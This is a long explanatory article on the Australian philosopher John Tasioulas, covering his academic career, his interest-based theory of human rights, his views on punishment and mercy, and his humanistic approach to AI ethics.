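# John Tasioulas: his career and work, from legal philosophy to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

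## Who is John Tasioulas, and how did his career run before he turned to AI?

John Tasioulas (born 1964) is an Australian moral and legal philosopher, known for his work on human rights, punishment and international law. From October 2020 to September 2025 he was the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI, part of the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Many websites, including some of Oxford's own, still list him as director. The Petrie-Flom Center's *John Tasioulas*, a newer biography from a health law centre at Harvard, describes him as a former director who lives in Sydney. Edward Harcourt is now the director, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt*.

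Before the Institute, Tasioulas spent 28 years in British universities, moving back and forth between law schools and philosophy departments.

### Melbourne

Tasioulas was the first person in his immediate family to go to high school. He attributes this to luck rather than merit in *First-Generation Philosopher*, an autobiographical essay for the website First-Gen Philosophers. His father had left school at eleven to work as a builder's labourer, and in his mother's village in northern Greece, nobody expected girls to go on to secondary school. At fourteen he won a place at Melbourne High School, a state school with a competitive entrance exam. He remembers two of its teachers with particular gratitude, Gary Allen in economics and Mary Bryan in English literature.

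He went on to a combined degree in law and philosophy at the University of Melbourne. Australian universities charged no tuition fees at the time because of a reform by Gough Whitlam's Labor government. Even so, philosophy looked like a risky career, and he writes that he will never know whether he would have tried it without a law degree to fall back on.

Sources differ on when he graduated. According to the curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *John Tasioulas*, last changed in 2013, he took his BA in 1986 and his LLB, the undergraduate law degree, in 1988. The University of Oxford's staff page, *John Tasioulas*, gives 1989 for both degrees. The curriculum vitae is probably more reliable, since it gives a separate date for each degree.

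He has given slightly different accounts of why he chose philosophy. In the essay, he writes that philosophy turned out to be a name for the conversations he had with his father as a boy, and that it was a way of keeping faith with his Greek roots in a society that taught him to be ashamed of them. It also let him work on justice and rights "without dirtying one's hands through direct complicity in a flawed system". He told Karagiannis, in *Greek Australian philosopher John Tasioulas on Artificial Intelligence and ethics*, that he came across Aristotle's *Politics* as a teenager and his interest snowballed from there. He still calls himself an Aristotelian.

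In the version he gave Brethour (2018) in *Big Questions*, Tasioulas was interested in law before philosophy. As a child he liked arguing about right and wrong, so he thought of becoming a lawyer. He discovered philosophy only "much later", and it appealed to him because it involved the same kind of argument without the lawyer's deference to human authority. These are all memories from decades later, so any one of them may be unreliable.

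Two lecturers at Melbourne, Hilary Charlesworth and Graeme Marshall, encouraged him to try for an academic career. Charlesworth later became a judge of the International Court of Justice. When Tasioulas worried aloud that there were very few jobs in philosophy, Marshall answered, "There's always room at the top, John." Marshall also suggested applying for a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for graduate study at Oxford. Tasioulas writes that he would never have considered it otherwise. He won the 1989 scholarship for the state of Victoria and moved to Britain that year.

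### The doctorate and the first job

At Oxford he belonged to Balliol College and worked towards a DPhil (Oxford's PhD). Schmidt Sciences' *John Tasioulas* records that his subject was moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or outlook, and that Joseph Raz supervised him. The subject grew out of his legal studies. He told Brethour that a central problem in international law was whether people from different cultures simply argue from premises that cannot be reconciled or can hope to find principles that are true for everyone. That problem leads to the question of whether human rights have universal authority or are one culture's standards imposed on the rest.

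Raz was an eminent supervisor. He had written his doctorate under H.L.A. Hart, the leading British legal philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, and from 1985 he held a personal chair in the philosophy of law at Oxford. His obituarist in the University of Oxford's *In Memoriam* ranks him among the three or four leading legal philosophers of the last hundred years. Few people in the field would disagree much with that ranking, even though a university's obituary of its own professor will be generous.

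Raz was also a famously hard teacher. In the University of Oxford's *Reminiscences*, published after his death, Aileen Kavanagh, whom he supervised in the late 1990s, recalled a first meeting in which he spent almost two hours on the problems with page one of a thirty-page paper, and then took her out to lunch. Tasioulas, who also contributed, accepted that there was some truth in the talk of Raz's "fierceness", but praised his "Herculean commitment to graduate supervision" and his patience with lawyers who had more confidence than philosophical training. He also teased Raz affectionately. Raz held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale, and Tasioulas remarked that his refusal to compromise over things like the format of a seminar rather belied the theory. Tasioulas later disagreed with Raz about the nature of human rights.

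The other Oxford philosopher he singles out is James Griffin, who was not his supervisor but whose mentorship he calls "exceptionally generous".

In 1992, two years into his doctorate and with nothing published, Tasioulas became Lecturer in Jurisprudence at the University of Glasgow's School of Law. Jurisprudence, or the philosophy of law, is the study of what law is and what makes it good or binding. A lectureship is the lowest permanent academic rank in British universities, roughly equivalent to an assistant professorship in the United States. The higher ranks are senior lecturer, reader and professor, though not every university uses all of these titles.

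He finished the thesis while doing the job and received the DPhil in 1996. In the First-Gen Philosophers essay, he says such an appointment would probably be unthinkable now, when people usually spend years on short, badly paid contracts before getting a permanent post. He does not know whether he would have kept going under those conditions. He thinks universities have in many ways become more hostile to students from working-class families than they were in his day.

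While at Glasgow, he also ran the jurisprudence section of the Society of Public Teachers of Law from 1996 to 1998.

### Corpus Christi College, Oxford

In 1998 Tasioulas returned to Oxford, this time in philosophy, as Fellow and Tutor at Corpus Christi College. A fellow is a member of a college's governing body, and a tutor teaches its undergraduates, usually one or two at a time. The fellowship came with a CUF (Common University Fund) lectureship, a type of post in which the college and the university share an academic.

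The records also conflict on when he was promoted to reader, a senior British academic rank just below professor that recognises distinction in research. The University of Oxford staff page lists him as Reader in Moral and Legal Philosophy from 1998. His curriculum vitae and a second Academia Europaea page, his member profile *John Tasioulas*, both give 2008. The later date is much more likely, because moving straight from a first lectureship to a readership would have been unusual, and the Oxford page seems to have combined two posts under a single span of years. The sources also differ on whether he left Corpus in 2010 or 2011.

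He was away from Oxford fairly often. The Arts and Humanities Research Board, then the main public funder of humanities research in Britain, paid for two periods of leave, over the winter of 2000–01 and in the first half of 2004. He also visited Australia several times, including the first three months of 2006, when he was a research fellow at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics at the Australian National University in Canberra, and 2007–08, when he returned there as an associate professor. He was presumably on leave, since his Corpus fellowship runs through those years without a break. He was writing about punishment, and in 2007–08 he was also a visiting fellow at Cambridge's Institute of Criminology.

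The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gave Tasioulas a small research grant of £6,132 in 2007 and a Research Development Award of £113,741 for 2008–10. From 2003 to 2009 he was also honorary secretary of the Society for Applied Philosophy, which promotes philosophical work on practical questions.

By 2012, six people had completed Oxford doctorates with Tasioulas as their main supervisor. The best documented of them is Kimberley Brownlee, now a professor at the University of British Columbia, who finished in 2007 with a thesis on civil disobedience. Raz was her second supervisor, and she writes in the University of Oxford collection that the two men did her "the kindness of marching in lockstep" about what needed fixing. Another of the six, A. Etinson (2012), later edited *Human Rights: Moral or Political?*, to which Tasioulas contributed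 a chapter.

The "D Smith" on the list is probably Dale Smith of Melbourne Law School, though the curriculum vitae gives 2003 for Smith's degree and his Oxford thesis is dated 2004. The thesis, *Making a Difference*, argues against legal philosophers who think that judges can ignore whether moral claims are objectively true, which is close to the problem Tasioulas had worked on for his own doctorate. The remaining three are T. Hayfa (2003), N. Ferreira (2009) and B. Krehoff (2011).

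### University College London

In 2011 Tasioulas moved to University College London (UCL) as Quain Professor of Jurisprudence in the Faculty of Laws. Named chairs like this one have their own titles, often a donor's name, and pass from one holder to the next. The move was a promotion, because "professor" in Britain has traditionally meant the top academic rank, while in America it is used for anyone who teaches at a university. It also took him back to a law school after more than a decade in philosophy.

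Most of his academic honours date from around this time. He gave the 'Or 'Emet Lecture at Osgoode Hall Law School in Canada in March 2011, on whether dignity is the foundation of human rights, and the Natural Law Lecture at Notre Dame's law school in the United States in April 2012. In 2013 he joined the philosophy, theology and religious studies section of Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy whose members elect new ones.

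He also kept formal ties with the places he had left. In 2011 Corpus made him an emeritus fellow, and he became a Distinguished Research Fellow of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Melbourne Law School named him an Honorary Professorial Fellow in 2013. His visiting posts over his career include spells at All Souls College, Oxford, and at Harvard, Chicago and Notre Dame.

### King's College London and the Yeoh Tiong Lay Centre

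He stayed at UCL for three years. In August 2014, Times Higher Education's *Appointments* (2014) reported that he would be the first holder of a new chair in politics, philosophy and law at King's College London. The chair came with the job of founding director of the Yeoh Tiong Lay Centre for Politics, Philosophy and Law, as King's College London's *School welcomes new faculty members* (2014) announced that autumn.

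In 2013 the Malaysian family of Mark Yeoh, who had graduated in law from King's in 1987, gave the law school £7 million. King's College London's *The Dickson Poon and Yeoh Tiong Lay gifts* describes this as the largest donation by a Malaysian family to any British university. The money set up the Centre, the chair and some other academic posts, and funded scholarships for the LLM, a master's degree in law. The Centre is named after the businessman Yeoh Tiong Lay. King's usually dates its founding to 2014, but the college's *Passing of Yeoh Tiong Lay, businessman, community leader and philanthropist* gives 2013, the year of the gift.

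The Centre belonged to the law school but worked with the departments of philosophy and political economy. Its role included teaching, and its work contributed to a law degree that King's had launched in 2012. The degree let students take modules in philosophy and political economy while still qualifying them for the legal profession. The Centre also hosts KJuris, a series of public workshops where visiting legal philosophers present their work. Another aim was to bring academic work closer to public decision-making.

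King's College London's *Yeoh Tiong Lay Centre for Politics, Philosophy & Law News Archive* gives some idea of what this meant in practice in 2017 and 2018. Tasioulas discussed presidential pardons on Australian national radio and appeared in two episodes of a television series on ethics, one about rights and one about punishment. In July 2018 seven commentators, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the Australian jurist Michael Kirby, debated his reports for the World Bank on human rights in an online symposium, and he wrote an extensive reply. The rest of the news is mostly about papers and prizes by a colleague, Massimo Renzo, who works on political authority and the ethics of war. The archive is a publicity page, so it shows the Centre at its busiest, and it is hard to tell from it how far the Centre influenced any decisions.

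When he was about to leave the Centre, Tasioulas gave an interview to Pickles (2020), *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, in which he described two difficulties of building it. The first was getting people from different disciplines to talk to each other productively. The same word can mean different things in two fields, so people misunderstand each other, and most academics would rather stay in their "intellectual comfort zone". The second was making the work accessible to legislators, scientists and ordinary citizens.

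Renzo took over as acting director in September 2020 and later succeeded Tasioulas in the chair as well, according to King's College London's *Centre for Politics, Philosophy and Law appoints new Chair and Director*. Tasioulas returned to Oxford in October 2020 as director of the new Institute and Professor of Ethics and Legal Philosophy. He told Pickles that he had always thought of Oxford as his intellectual home.

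## What did he argue about human rights, punishment and law?

Philosophers and lawyers know Tasioulas best for his account of what justifies human rights. He developed it in a series of papers from 2007 onwards, then used it to criticise how lawyers and United Nations bodies talk about human rights. His main papers on punishment are slightly earlier. His work on both subjects rests on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values that cannot be reduced to one.

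### Two views of what a human right is

Tasioulas holds the orthodox view that human rights are moral rights that all people have simply because they are human, whether or not any government or treaty recognises them. The main alternative is the political view, which goes back to John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Its supporters define human rights by a political role, such as testing a state's legitimacy or justifying international intervention. Joseph Raz, Tasioulas's old supervisor, came to hold a version of it in which human rights limit sovereignty, so a government that violates them can't tell outsiders that its conduct is none of their business. The political theorist Charles Beitz starts from the international practice that has developed since 1945 and asks what role human rights play in it.

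*Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law* (2019) illustrates the difference between the orthodox and political views with a hypothetical case in which human rights morality requires a fair division of housework. Tasioulas thinks the law should not enforce this, and presumably no foreign state should either. A fair division of housework could still be a human right on the orthodox view, but not on the political view.

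Beitz, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum have tried to explain the purpose of human rights law without appealing to universal moral rights, using values such as urgent interests, decent welfare or human capabilities. Tasioulas replies that they still have to say how far the law should secure these values, and that doing so often brings moral rights back into the explanation. An opponent could fairly ask how he settles that question himself.

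### From interests to rights

Tasioulas answers with a four-step argument in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015). X stands for what the right is a right to, such as freedom from torture.

1. In a given historical period, having X serves at least one basic interest of every human being.
2. In each person's case, that interest is important enough to make a case for placing duties on others.
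3. Those duties are feasible, given human nature and the social conditions of the period.
4. So all human beings in that period have a right to X.

Interests, in this sense, are things that make a person's life go better, such as health, physical security, autonomy, understanding, friendship, achievement and play. Tasioulas regards them as objective, meaning they are good for people whether or not people want them. His list is open-ended, and several interests can support a single right.

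These interests give rise to rights partly because the people who have them share human dignity, the equal moral status of every human being. Tasioulas bases this status on membership of a species with characteristic features such as memory, language, a limited lifespan and the ability to act on reasons. A newborn baby therefore has it as fully as a scientific genius. Tasioulas admits that this view needs much more defence. It obviously lacks an explanation of why membership of a species should matter more than what an individual can do or feel, though he does allow that animals may have rights on some other basis.

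Tasioulas also uses dignity to answer a standard objection to basing rights on interests. The objection is that this would make it right to torture one innocent person to save three others from torture, since that protects more interests overall. Tasioulas answers that maximising the total is not the only way to respond to interests. People matter in themselves, so we may not separate their interests from them and add those interests up. For the same reason, patients who need a transplant have no right to take a healthy person's organs by force, even if more people would live.

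For Tasioulas, an interest grounds a right only if it can justify a duty. A duty binds people whatever they happen to want, excludes some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh, and makes them blameworthy if they break it without excuse. Many important interests can't justify a duty. Few things add more to a life than romantic love, but nobody has a right to it, because love given as a duty is no longer what the other person wanted.

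Tasioulas also argues that a human right exists only if others can fulfil the matching duty for everybody at once. He disagrees with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who had suggested looking at each person's claim in isolation. There is no right to live in luxury, because the world lacks the resources to provide that for everyone, but there is very probably a right to an adequate standard of living.

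Finally, the duty must not be too burdensome for the people who bear it, and it must not crowd out other rights. Tasioulas does not count some burdens. A racist may be outraged to see black children at his own children's school, but his outrage comes from a moral mistake, so it has no bearing on whether the right exists.

Tasioulas argues that human rights change over time because they depend on what is possible and affordable. He thinks there may now be a right to help with reproduction, including IVF, and that this right did not exist before the technology. He also thinks climate change could one day end some present rights.

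The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different objection. She argued that people have a right to something only if moral reasoning alone can establish who must provide it, and that for rights like food and health care it usually can't, because institutions have to divide up the work. In "The Moral Reality of Human Rights" (2007), Tasioulas rejected this condition as too strict. He argued that it is enough for others to have a duty to secure the same thing for every person, and that societies may divide up that duty in different ways.

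He does not think philosophy can supply a decisive test for when an interest is strong enough to justify a duty. He is probably right, but it means two people could accept all four steps and still disagree about whether there is a human right to, say, a university education.

### An example: the right to health

International law recognises a right to the "highest attainable standard" of health. If that means one very high standard for everybody, genetic differences make it impossible. It might instead mean the best health each person could reach with the body they have. But a duty to bring that about would license constant interference in people's diet, work and leisure, which would damage the autonomy of the people the duty was supposed to benefit.

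So the right has to be a right to health care, which people can largely choose whether to use. Even then, Tasioulas thinks that the highest attainable standard of care would cost too much and leave too little for other rights. The right is therefore to some less lavish level of care, which the argument does not determine.

He also limits the right to health to medical treatment, public health measures and the social conditions that affect health. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the main treaty on such rights, links it to many other things, including education, work and freedom from torture. Tasioulas says that torture, though it harms people's health, violates a different right, and that there would be little point in listing rights separately if every right that serves health became part of the right to health.

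### The dispute with Griffin and Miller

James Griffin, Tasioulas's mentor at Oxford, had a narrower theory. He derived human rights only from normative agency, the capacity to choose and pursue a worthwhile life. David Miller, another Oxford theorist, derives them from basic needs, the conditions for a minimally decent life in any society.

Tasioulas objects that Griffin's and Miller's theories both leave out some rights and justify others only indirectly. Griffin denied that newborn babies have human rights, since they are not yet agents. He also had to explain the wrong of torture by the victim's loss of the power to decide, though the pain is an obvious part of what makes it wrong. Miller's theory protects people from having a religion forced on them, but not their freedom to found a church or seek converts. It also cannot easily explain why a state that meets women's basic needs may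 not bar them from public office.

Griffin worried that if any interest can ground a right, rights will "fill most of the domain of well-being". He pointed out that a person who treats their spouse callously for years may cause more suffering than a short period of torture, yet that cruelty alone violates no human right. Tasioulas replies that the test for duties limits what counts as a right, and that Griffin needs such a test too, because people do not have a right to everything that supports their agency. In the marriage example, spouses owe each other many things that they do not owe to human beings in general.

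Miller objects that a long list of rights can't be justified to people of every culture, because a justification has to connect with what they already believe. Tasioulas replies that Miller's own list may fail that test, because female genital mutilation is widespread in some cultures, whose members may not see protection from it as a basic need.

In *Taking Rights out of Human Rights* (2010), Tasioulas accused Griffin of confusing rights with the interests behind them. Later, in *Saving Human Rights*, he illustrated the point with two cases. A murderer in prison has lost his liberty, but his right to liberty is intact, because it never protected him from just punishment. If the police lock innocent people in a building for a day to stop a terrorist attack, they infringe those people's right to liberty, even if they are justified, and owe them an apology and perhaps compensation. Anyone who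 equates the right to liberty with the interest in it will have trouble telling the two cases apart.

### The World Bank reports

The treaty on economic, social and cultural rights lets states fulfil many of their duties gradually, as resources allow, but every state must fulfil its minimum core obligations at once. In 2017 Tasioulas wrote two reports on these obligations for the World Bank, as part of a project supported by the Nordic Trust Fund.

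One report, *Human Rights in the Here and Now*, explains the idea of minimum core obligations, sets out a five-step procedure for identifying them and replies to critics. The other, on health, argues that the idea can help governments set priorities when health resources are scarce, according to King's College London's *Minimum Core Obligations* (2018). Tasioulas told the human rights website EachOther that he wanted to "rehabilitate" minimum core obligations.

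The UN Committee had expanded the idea of minimum core obligations too far. Its minimum core for health includes a national public health strategy based on epidemiological evidence. Tasioulas notes that even the richest countries would struggle to deliver this. Angelina Fisher, who wrote a companion report on education, describes a similar expansion in her abstract on the World Bank's *Minimum Core Obligations of Socio-Economic Rights* (2018) page. Tasioulas accepts that these obligations take effect immediately but rejects the Committee's further claim that states may never suspend them, even in an emergency.

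He also does not think that a minimum core obligation must be something a citizen can claim in court. His main example is a South African case about nevirapine, a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The government had restricted the drug to research and training sites. The Constitutional Court ruled this unreasonable, but did not say that everyone could claim the drug immediately. Tasioulas thinks the idea of a minimum core is implicit in some of the court's health decisions, though the judges avoided spelling it out.

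Michael Kirby, who had served on a UN panel on access to medicines, attended the 2018 symposium on the reports. King's College London reported that Tasioulas, replying to the commentators, discussed how far feasibility should shape human rights duties and in what sense minimum core obligations have "immediate effect". Both questions are awkward for him. A core that is the same everywhere has to be low enough for the poorest state to afford, so it requires very little of other states. But it is less clear what makes the core a minimum if it varies with a state's resources.

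### Human rights law and its critics

Work on these reports convinced Tasioulas that something had gone wrong with human rights law more generally. In *Saving Human Rights* he starts from what he calls the Formative Aim Thesis, which holds that the main purpose of international human rights law is to give effect to universal moral rights, as far as is appropriate, by granting everyone the same set of legal rights.

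He finds support in the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, when both sides of a dispute over intellectual property assumed that the Declaration should contain moral rights. Common-law countries opposed including intellectual property because they saw it as an incentive for inventors rather than a moral right. Civil-law countries, which had long recognised the moral rights of authors, wanted it included.

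Buchanan objects that a legal human right needs no matching moral right to justify it. *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, suggests that this is hard to reconcile with one influential view of legal authority, on which the law should give people reasons that match the moral reasons they already have. Tasioulas himself answers that he never thought the law should mirror morality exactly. In his view, the law may leave out moral rights that it can't usefully enforce, or add legal rights that help to protect moral ones, so long as moral rights remain the reason for doing so.

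Tasioulas thinks lawyers go wrong when they treat interests as rights. He sees this mistake in proportionality, a method by which judges count almost any legally recognised interest as a right and then ask whether the government had good enough reasons to interfere with it. Mattias Kumm, who defends the method, accepts that under it a person "does not have very much" in having a right. Tasioulas considers that enough reason to reject it. A defender could still reply that the method leads judges to better decisions in practice, but Tasioulas doubts this and thinks it would give judges too much discretion anyway.

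He also argues that lawyers rely too much on courts. In Brazil and Colombia, where people can sue for health care, better-off patients have sometimes used the courts to take a larger share of a fixed health budget, at the expense of the poor.

He tentatively suggests that such faults help explain the populist backlash against human rights, but this claim is weaker because he has little direct evidence for it.

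He then responds to two critics from opposite sides of politics. One is the American law professor Eric Posner, who argues that there are now so many human rights that a state can always excuse neglecting one by pointing to another, and that development economics is a better guide to helping the poor. Tasioulas partly agrees with the first point, but his solution is to cut back the law and develop the idea of minimum core obligations. On the second, he replies that Posner assumes the goal is to do the most good overall, whereas human rights rule out torture even when it would increase the general welfare.

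The historian Samuel Moyn attacks Tasioulas from the left. Their exchange began with Moyn's chapter "Human Rights in Heaven", in the Etinson volume. In an extract in the blog post *Celestial perspective on rights?* (2014), Moyn argues that philosophers in the English-speaking world mostly disdained natural rights from about the 1790s to the 1970s, and that their current debate dates only from Rawls's work in the late 1990s. In the introduction to his reply, *Philosophizing the Real World of Human Rights* (2014), Tasioulas complained that Moyn had mistreated his arguments, but said they both aimed to engage critically with human rights in the real world.

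Moyn's larger charge is that human rights became the last utopia after socialism declined, and then did too little about economic inequality. Tasioulas replies that Moyn never says exactly what kind of equality he wants, that Moyn underestimates how much inequality would disappear if every state fully respected human rights, and that human rights were never supposed to deliver everything of value. The last reply is good, but it concedes a fair amount to Moyn, who also thinks that human rights are not enough.

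Tasioulas and Moyn both spoke at a 2019 symposium at Vanderbilt University, where the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink commented on their papers. In *Human Rights, Responsibilities, and Democracy*, Sikkink (2019) observed that Tasioulas had contrasted human rights law with morality, that Moyn had contrasted it with democracy, and that both had found it wanting. She disagreed and, like Beitz, would rather start from what many states have agreed than from one philosopher's criteria. She called it futile to sort the real human rights in the Universal Declaration from the rest, but she welcomed Tasioulas's call for more scrutiny of new rights.

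Tasioulas already partly answers Sikkink in his article. He argues that flawed people made these laws, and that it is "a kind of idolatry" to treat the laws as the last word on morality. That is fair, but philosophers are fallible too, and Sikkink's point was about whose judgement to start from.

### Punishment and mercy

Tasioulas defends a communicative theory of punishment, the view that the main point of punishment is to convey deserved censure to the wrongdoer. How severe the sentence should be depends on how serious the wrong was. A judge who imposes a harsher sentence than the wrong warrants to deter others punishes unjustly. Tasioulas thinks the right not to suffer more than one deserves is a strong candidate for a human right.

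A judge who gives an offender less than the deserved sentence seems to act unjustly if justice requires the full sentence, but doesn't seem to show mercy if justice allows a lighter one. In "Mercy" (2003) and "Punishment and Repentance" (2006), Tasioulas avoids this dilemma by treating justice and mercy as separate values, each of which can give a judge a reason when sentencing. He groups mercy with charity, which people can have a duty to show even though nobody has a right to receive it. An offender who gets the full deserved sentence therefore has no complaint of injustice, even if the judge ought to have been more lenient.

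Repentance is his main example of a reason for mercy. It can't change how serious the crime was, so the deserved sentence stays the same. But a person who has repented has already accepted the censure that punishment is supposed to convey, which helps explain why a judge might impose a lighter one. In the 2015 chapter he adds that the case for mercy must draw on the common good as well as the benefit to the offender.

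Tasioulas gives mercy a place in sentencing itself, whereas Antony Duff, the best-known defender of a communicative theory of punishment, sees it as an intrusion into criminal justice from outside. Tasioulas has also applied this idea to human rights, and one of his criticisms of the human rights movement is that it is uncompromising about punishing people responsible for gross violations.

### International law and the rule of law

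In 2010 Tasioulas and the Swiss legal scholar Samantha Besson edited *The Philosophy of International Law*, a collection that includes Raz's main statement of the political view of human rights. In his chapter, Tasioulas considers when international law has legitimate authority. He builds on Raz's idea that an authority is legitimate if people better act on the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement.

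Tasioulas later took up the more practical question of whether a government should join a human rights treaty that helps foreigners but slightly weakens rights at home. The question arises if two findings hold. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties do most good in countries that are partly democratic or moving towards democracy, and Andrew Guzman and Katerina Linos argued that the same treaties can lower standards in countries that already do well. Tasioulas is inclined to say that a government may join such a treaty, provided that it gives its own citizens' rights extra weight, though not absolute priority. He does not say how much extra weight those rights should get.

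He edited *The Cambridge Companion to the Philosophy of Law* (2020) and wrote its chapter on the rule of law, the ideal that power is exercised through public, general and predictable rules that bind officials too. He prefers this narrow definition to broader ones that include human rights or democracy. Under it, a state could uphold the rule of law and still have unjust laws.

The two ideals can also conflict. Tasioulas argues that when judges decide for themselves what a vague human right requires, they often have to choose between several reasonable answers, and so they make new law and apply it to past events. Courts could reduce this problem by applying such rulings only to future cases, but he thinks a question of legitimacy would remain.

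## How did he carry this philosophy into the ethics of AI?

Tasioulas wrote his first general essay on AI, *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), while he was still at King's. It contains most of the ideas he later developed at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, supported the work with a grant, but he criticised the institute's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles. He found some too obvious to be worth stating and others too vague to be useful.

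He also had deeper complaints about lists of this kind. Their drafters pick out a few values as the ones that matter for AI, when any human value might turn out to matter. They also tend to confuse what is valuable with what people believe is valuable. One Asilomar principle would have superintelligence serve "widely shared ethical ideals", but a widely shared ideal can be wrong. Tasioulas warns that ethics will degenerate into "a branch of the public relations industry" if engineers try to discover it by polling the public. He objects on similar grounds to the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on AI, which start from human rights law.

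### Five headings

Tasioulas sorts the moral questions under five headings, whose initials spell FIRST.

Functionality is about whether a system achieves a worthwhile goal reliably, without wasting resources or violating moral norms. His example is COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Its predictions were right about 70% of the time, but it wrongly rated black offenders as high risk twice as often as white offenders, and wrongly rated white offenders as low risk twice as often as black offenders. Even an unbiased version would trouble him, because it would judge a person by how other people with similar characteristics had behaved. But he thinks an imperfect system can be worth having in some settings. For example, a robot doctor that is worse than a human one may still do a lot of good in a place with no doctors.

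Under inherent significance, he asks whether it matters in itself that a machine does something instead of a person. Some long-term unemployed people apply for jobs for months without a human ever reading their applications. Even if the software chooses as well as an average recruiter, Tasioulas finds the process cold and possibly disrespectful, though he admits that the worry is hard to state precisely. Sometimes the absence of a human is welcome, as when a robot helps an elderly person to bathe and spares them embarrassment.

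Under rights and responsibilities, Tasioulas considers the status of the machines. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Tasioulas compares this to the deodand, an old English rule under which an owner forfeited an animal or object that had harmed someone, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. He doubts that present machines have any moral claim to rights, so for him the question is whether legal personality would do more good than harm. One danger is that manufacturers would use it to escape liability.

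Side-effects include unemployment and the loss of skills, such as when pilots rely on automation and then can't cope in an emergency. Threats come from systems that someone has built or hijacked to do harm, such as bots that pose as people and flood social media with propaganda. Tasioulas thinks stronger democratic control is the best answer to most of these threats, but one of the gravest threatens democracy itself, so there may not be much time to strengthen that control.

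He adds that law is only one way to deal with such problems. For instance, a person might have strong moral reasons not to use a sex robot, even though the law should leave them free to use one. Society could still discourage the practice through taxes, zoning and advertising rules. He worries that technology companies will let their own codes of ethics take the place of laws, or shape the laws to suit themselves.

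### The case against preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Tasioulas attacks preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. He suspects that it is the default moral theory of leading people in AI, and his main example is *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Tasioulas thinks the theory appeals to AI scientists because it turns ethics into prediction and optimisation, which they are good at. Governments and economists often follow a cruder version that uses wealth to measure how far people's preferences are satisfied.

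He considers the objections to this theory fatal. If enough Romans want to watch lions eat a few Christians, their preferences could outweigh the victims' wish to live. Many preferences also rest on prejudice or false information, or were formed to make an oppressive life bearable. Ethics has to ask what we should prefer, so our existing preferences can't be the final measure of value. In *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (St George's House, 2023), he calls this sort of data-based approach a hollowing out of ethics.

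Defenders can answer some of this. The economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, and counted what people would want if they were well informed. On his view, the Romans' bloodlust would not count. Tasioulas mentions such "patched-up" theories but does not examine them. He could reply that we need some standard other than preferences to decide which preferences to exclude, and I think this works against Harsanyi.

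The best defence of preferences is more practical. An AI system may serve millions of people who disagree about how to live, and someone has to decide what it should aim at. If its designers build in a list of objective goods, they impose their own views on everyone else. Russell would instead have machines learn what people want and remain uncertain about it, which leaves people with more authority over their own lives. John Rawls made a related argument for keeping contested moral truths out of political justification. Tasioulas replies that how to respond to disagreement is itself a moral question. That is true, but it doesn't settle whose view of the good life an engineer should use.

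### Plural values, procedures and participation

Tasioulas calls his alternative "humanistic ethics", an approach to AI that draws on the full range of human values and on the humanities. It starts from value pluralism, so no single idea, such as trustworthiness or human rights, is the key to AI ethics. Human rights, for example, can't account for everything that matters, because AI affects the environment as well as people, and mercy matters even though nobody has a right to it.

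Tasioulas also argues that values are often incommensurable, so a choice may have several reasonable answers and no best one. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend algorithms to reduce unwanted variation between human decisions. They treat bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. But a judge may also need to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's children. Two judges who weigh these things differently may both be reasonable.

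Tasioulas has also helped to model plural values in software. He co-wrote "Value Kaleidoscope", a paper for the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with Taylor Sorensen, Yejin Choi and other computer scientists. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties at stake in about 31,000 situations written by people. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for instance, honesty counts against the lie and kindness counts in favour of it. The resulting dataset has about 218,000 entries, and human raters judged 91% of them to be good.

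The team then used the dataset to train a smaller model, Kaleido, which lists the values relevant to a new situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes the action. Human raters preferred its lists to GPT-4's. Researchers, including some from the same team, have since used the dataset to test whether a chatbot's answers cover a range of values. But the entries came from a language model, so they may reflect gaps in what it learned. A list of competing values also doesn't settle which should take priority.

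Humanistic ethics is also concerned with procedures, not only outcomes. Tasioulas thinks accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, so patients have little reason to care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. He thinks that in criminal sentencing it also matters who decides and how.

Tasioulas also emphasises participation. He thinks a good life consists of succeeding at worthwhile activities, not of passively receiving a pleasant result, so a government that made everyone content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply would not have given them good lives. He makes a similar argument about politics, citing a 2021 poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. Even if the machines made better laws, he argues, citizens would lose a process that treats them as free and equal.

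### A prison sentence from an algorithm

Sentencing is a good test of these ideas because human judges are inconsistent, as they are in other areas of law. When American asylum cases were assigned at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An algorithm would at least treat identical cases identically. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that only the result matters, so an AI judge would be acceptable if its opinions persuaded a panel of legal experts as well as human judges' opinions do.

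In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) replies that the rule of law also places requirements on the decision process. He keeps to his narrow definition of the rule of law, partly because it gives AI the best chance of meeting it. One requirement is congruence, which means that officials decide cases by the law they have announced. He argues that such requirements are meant to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on them.

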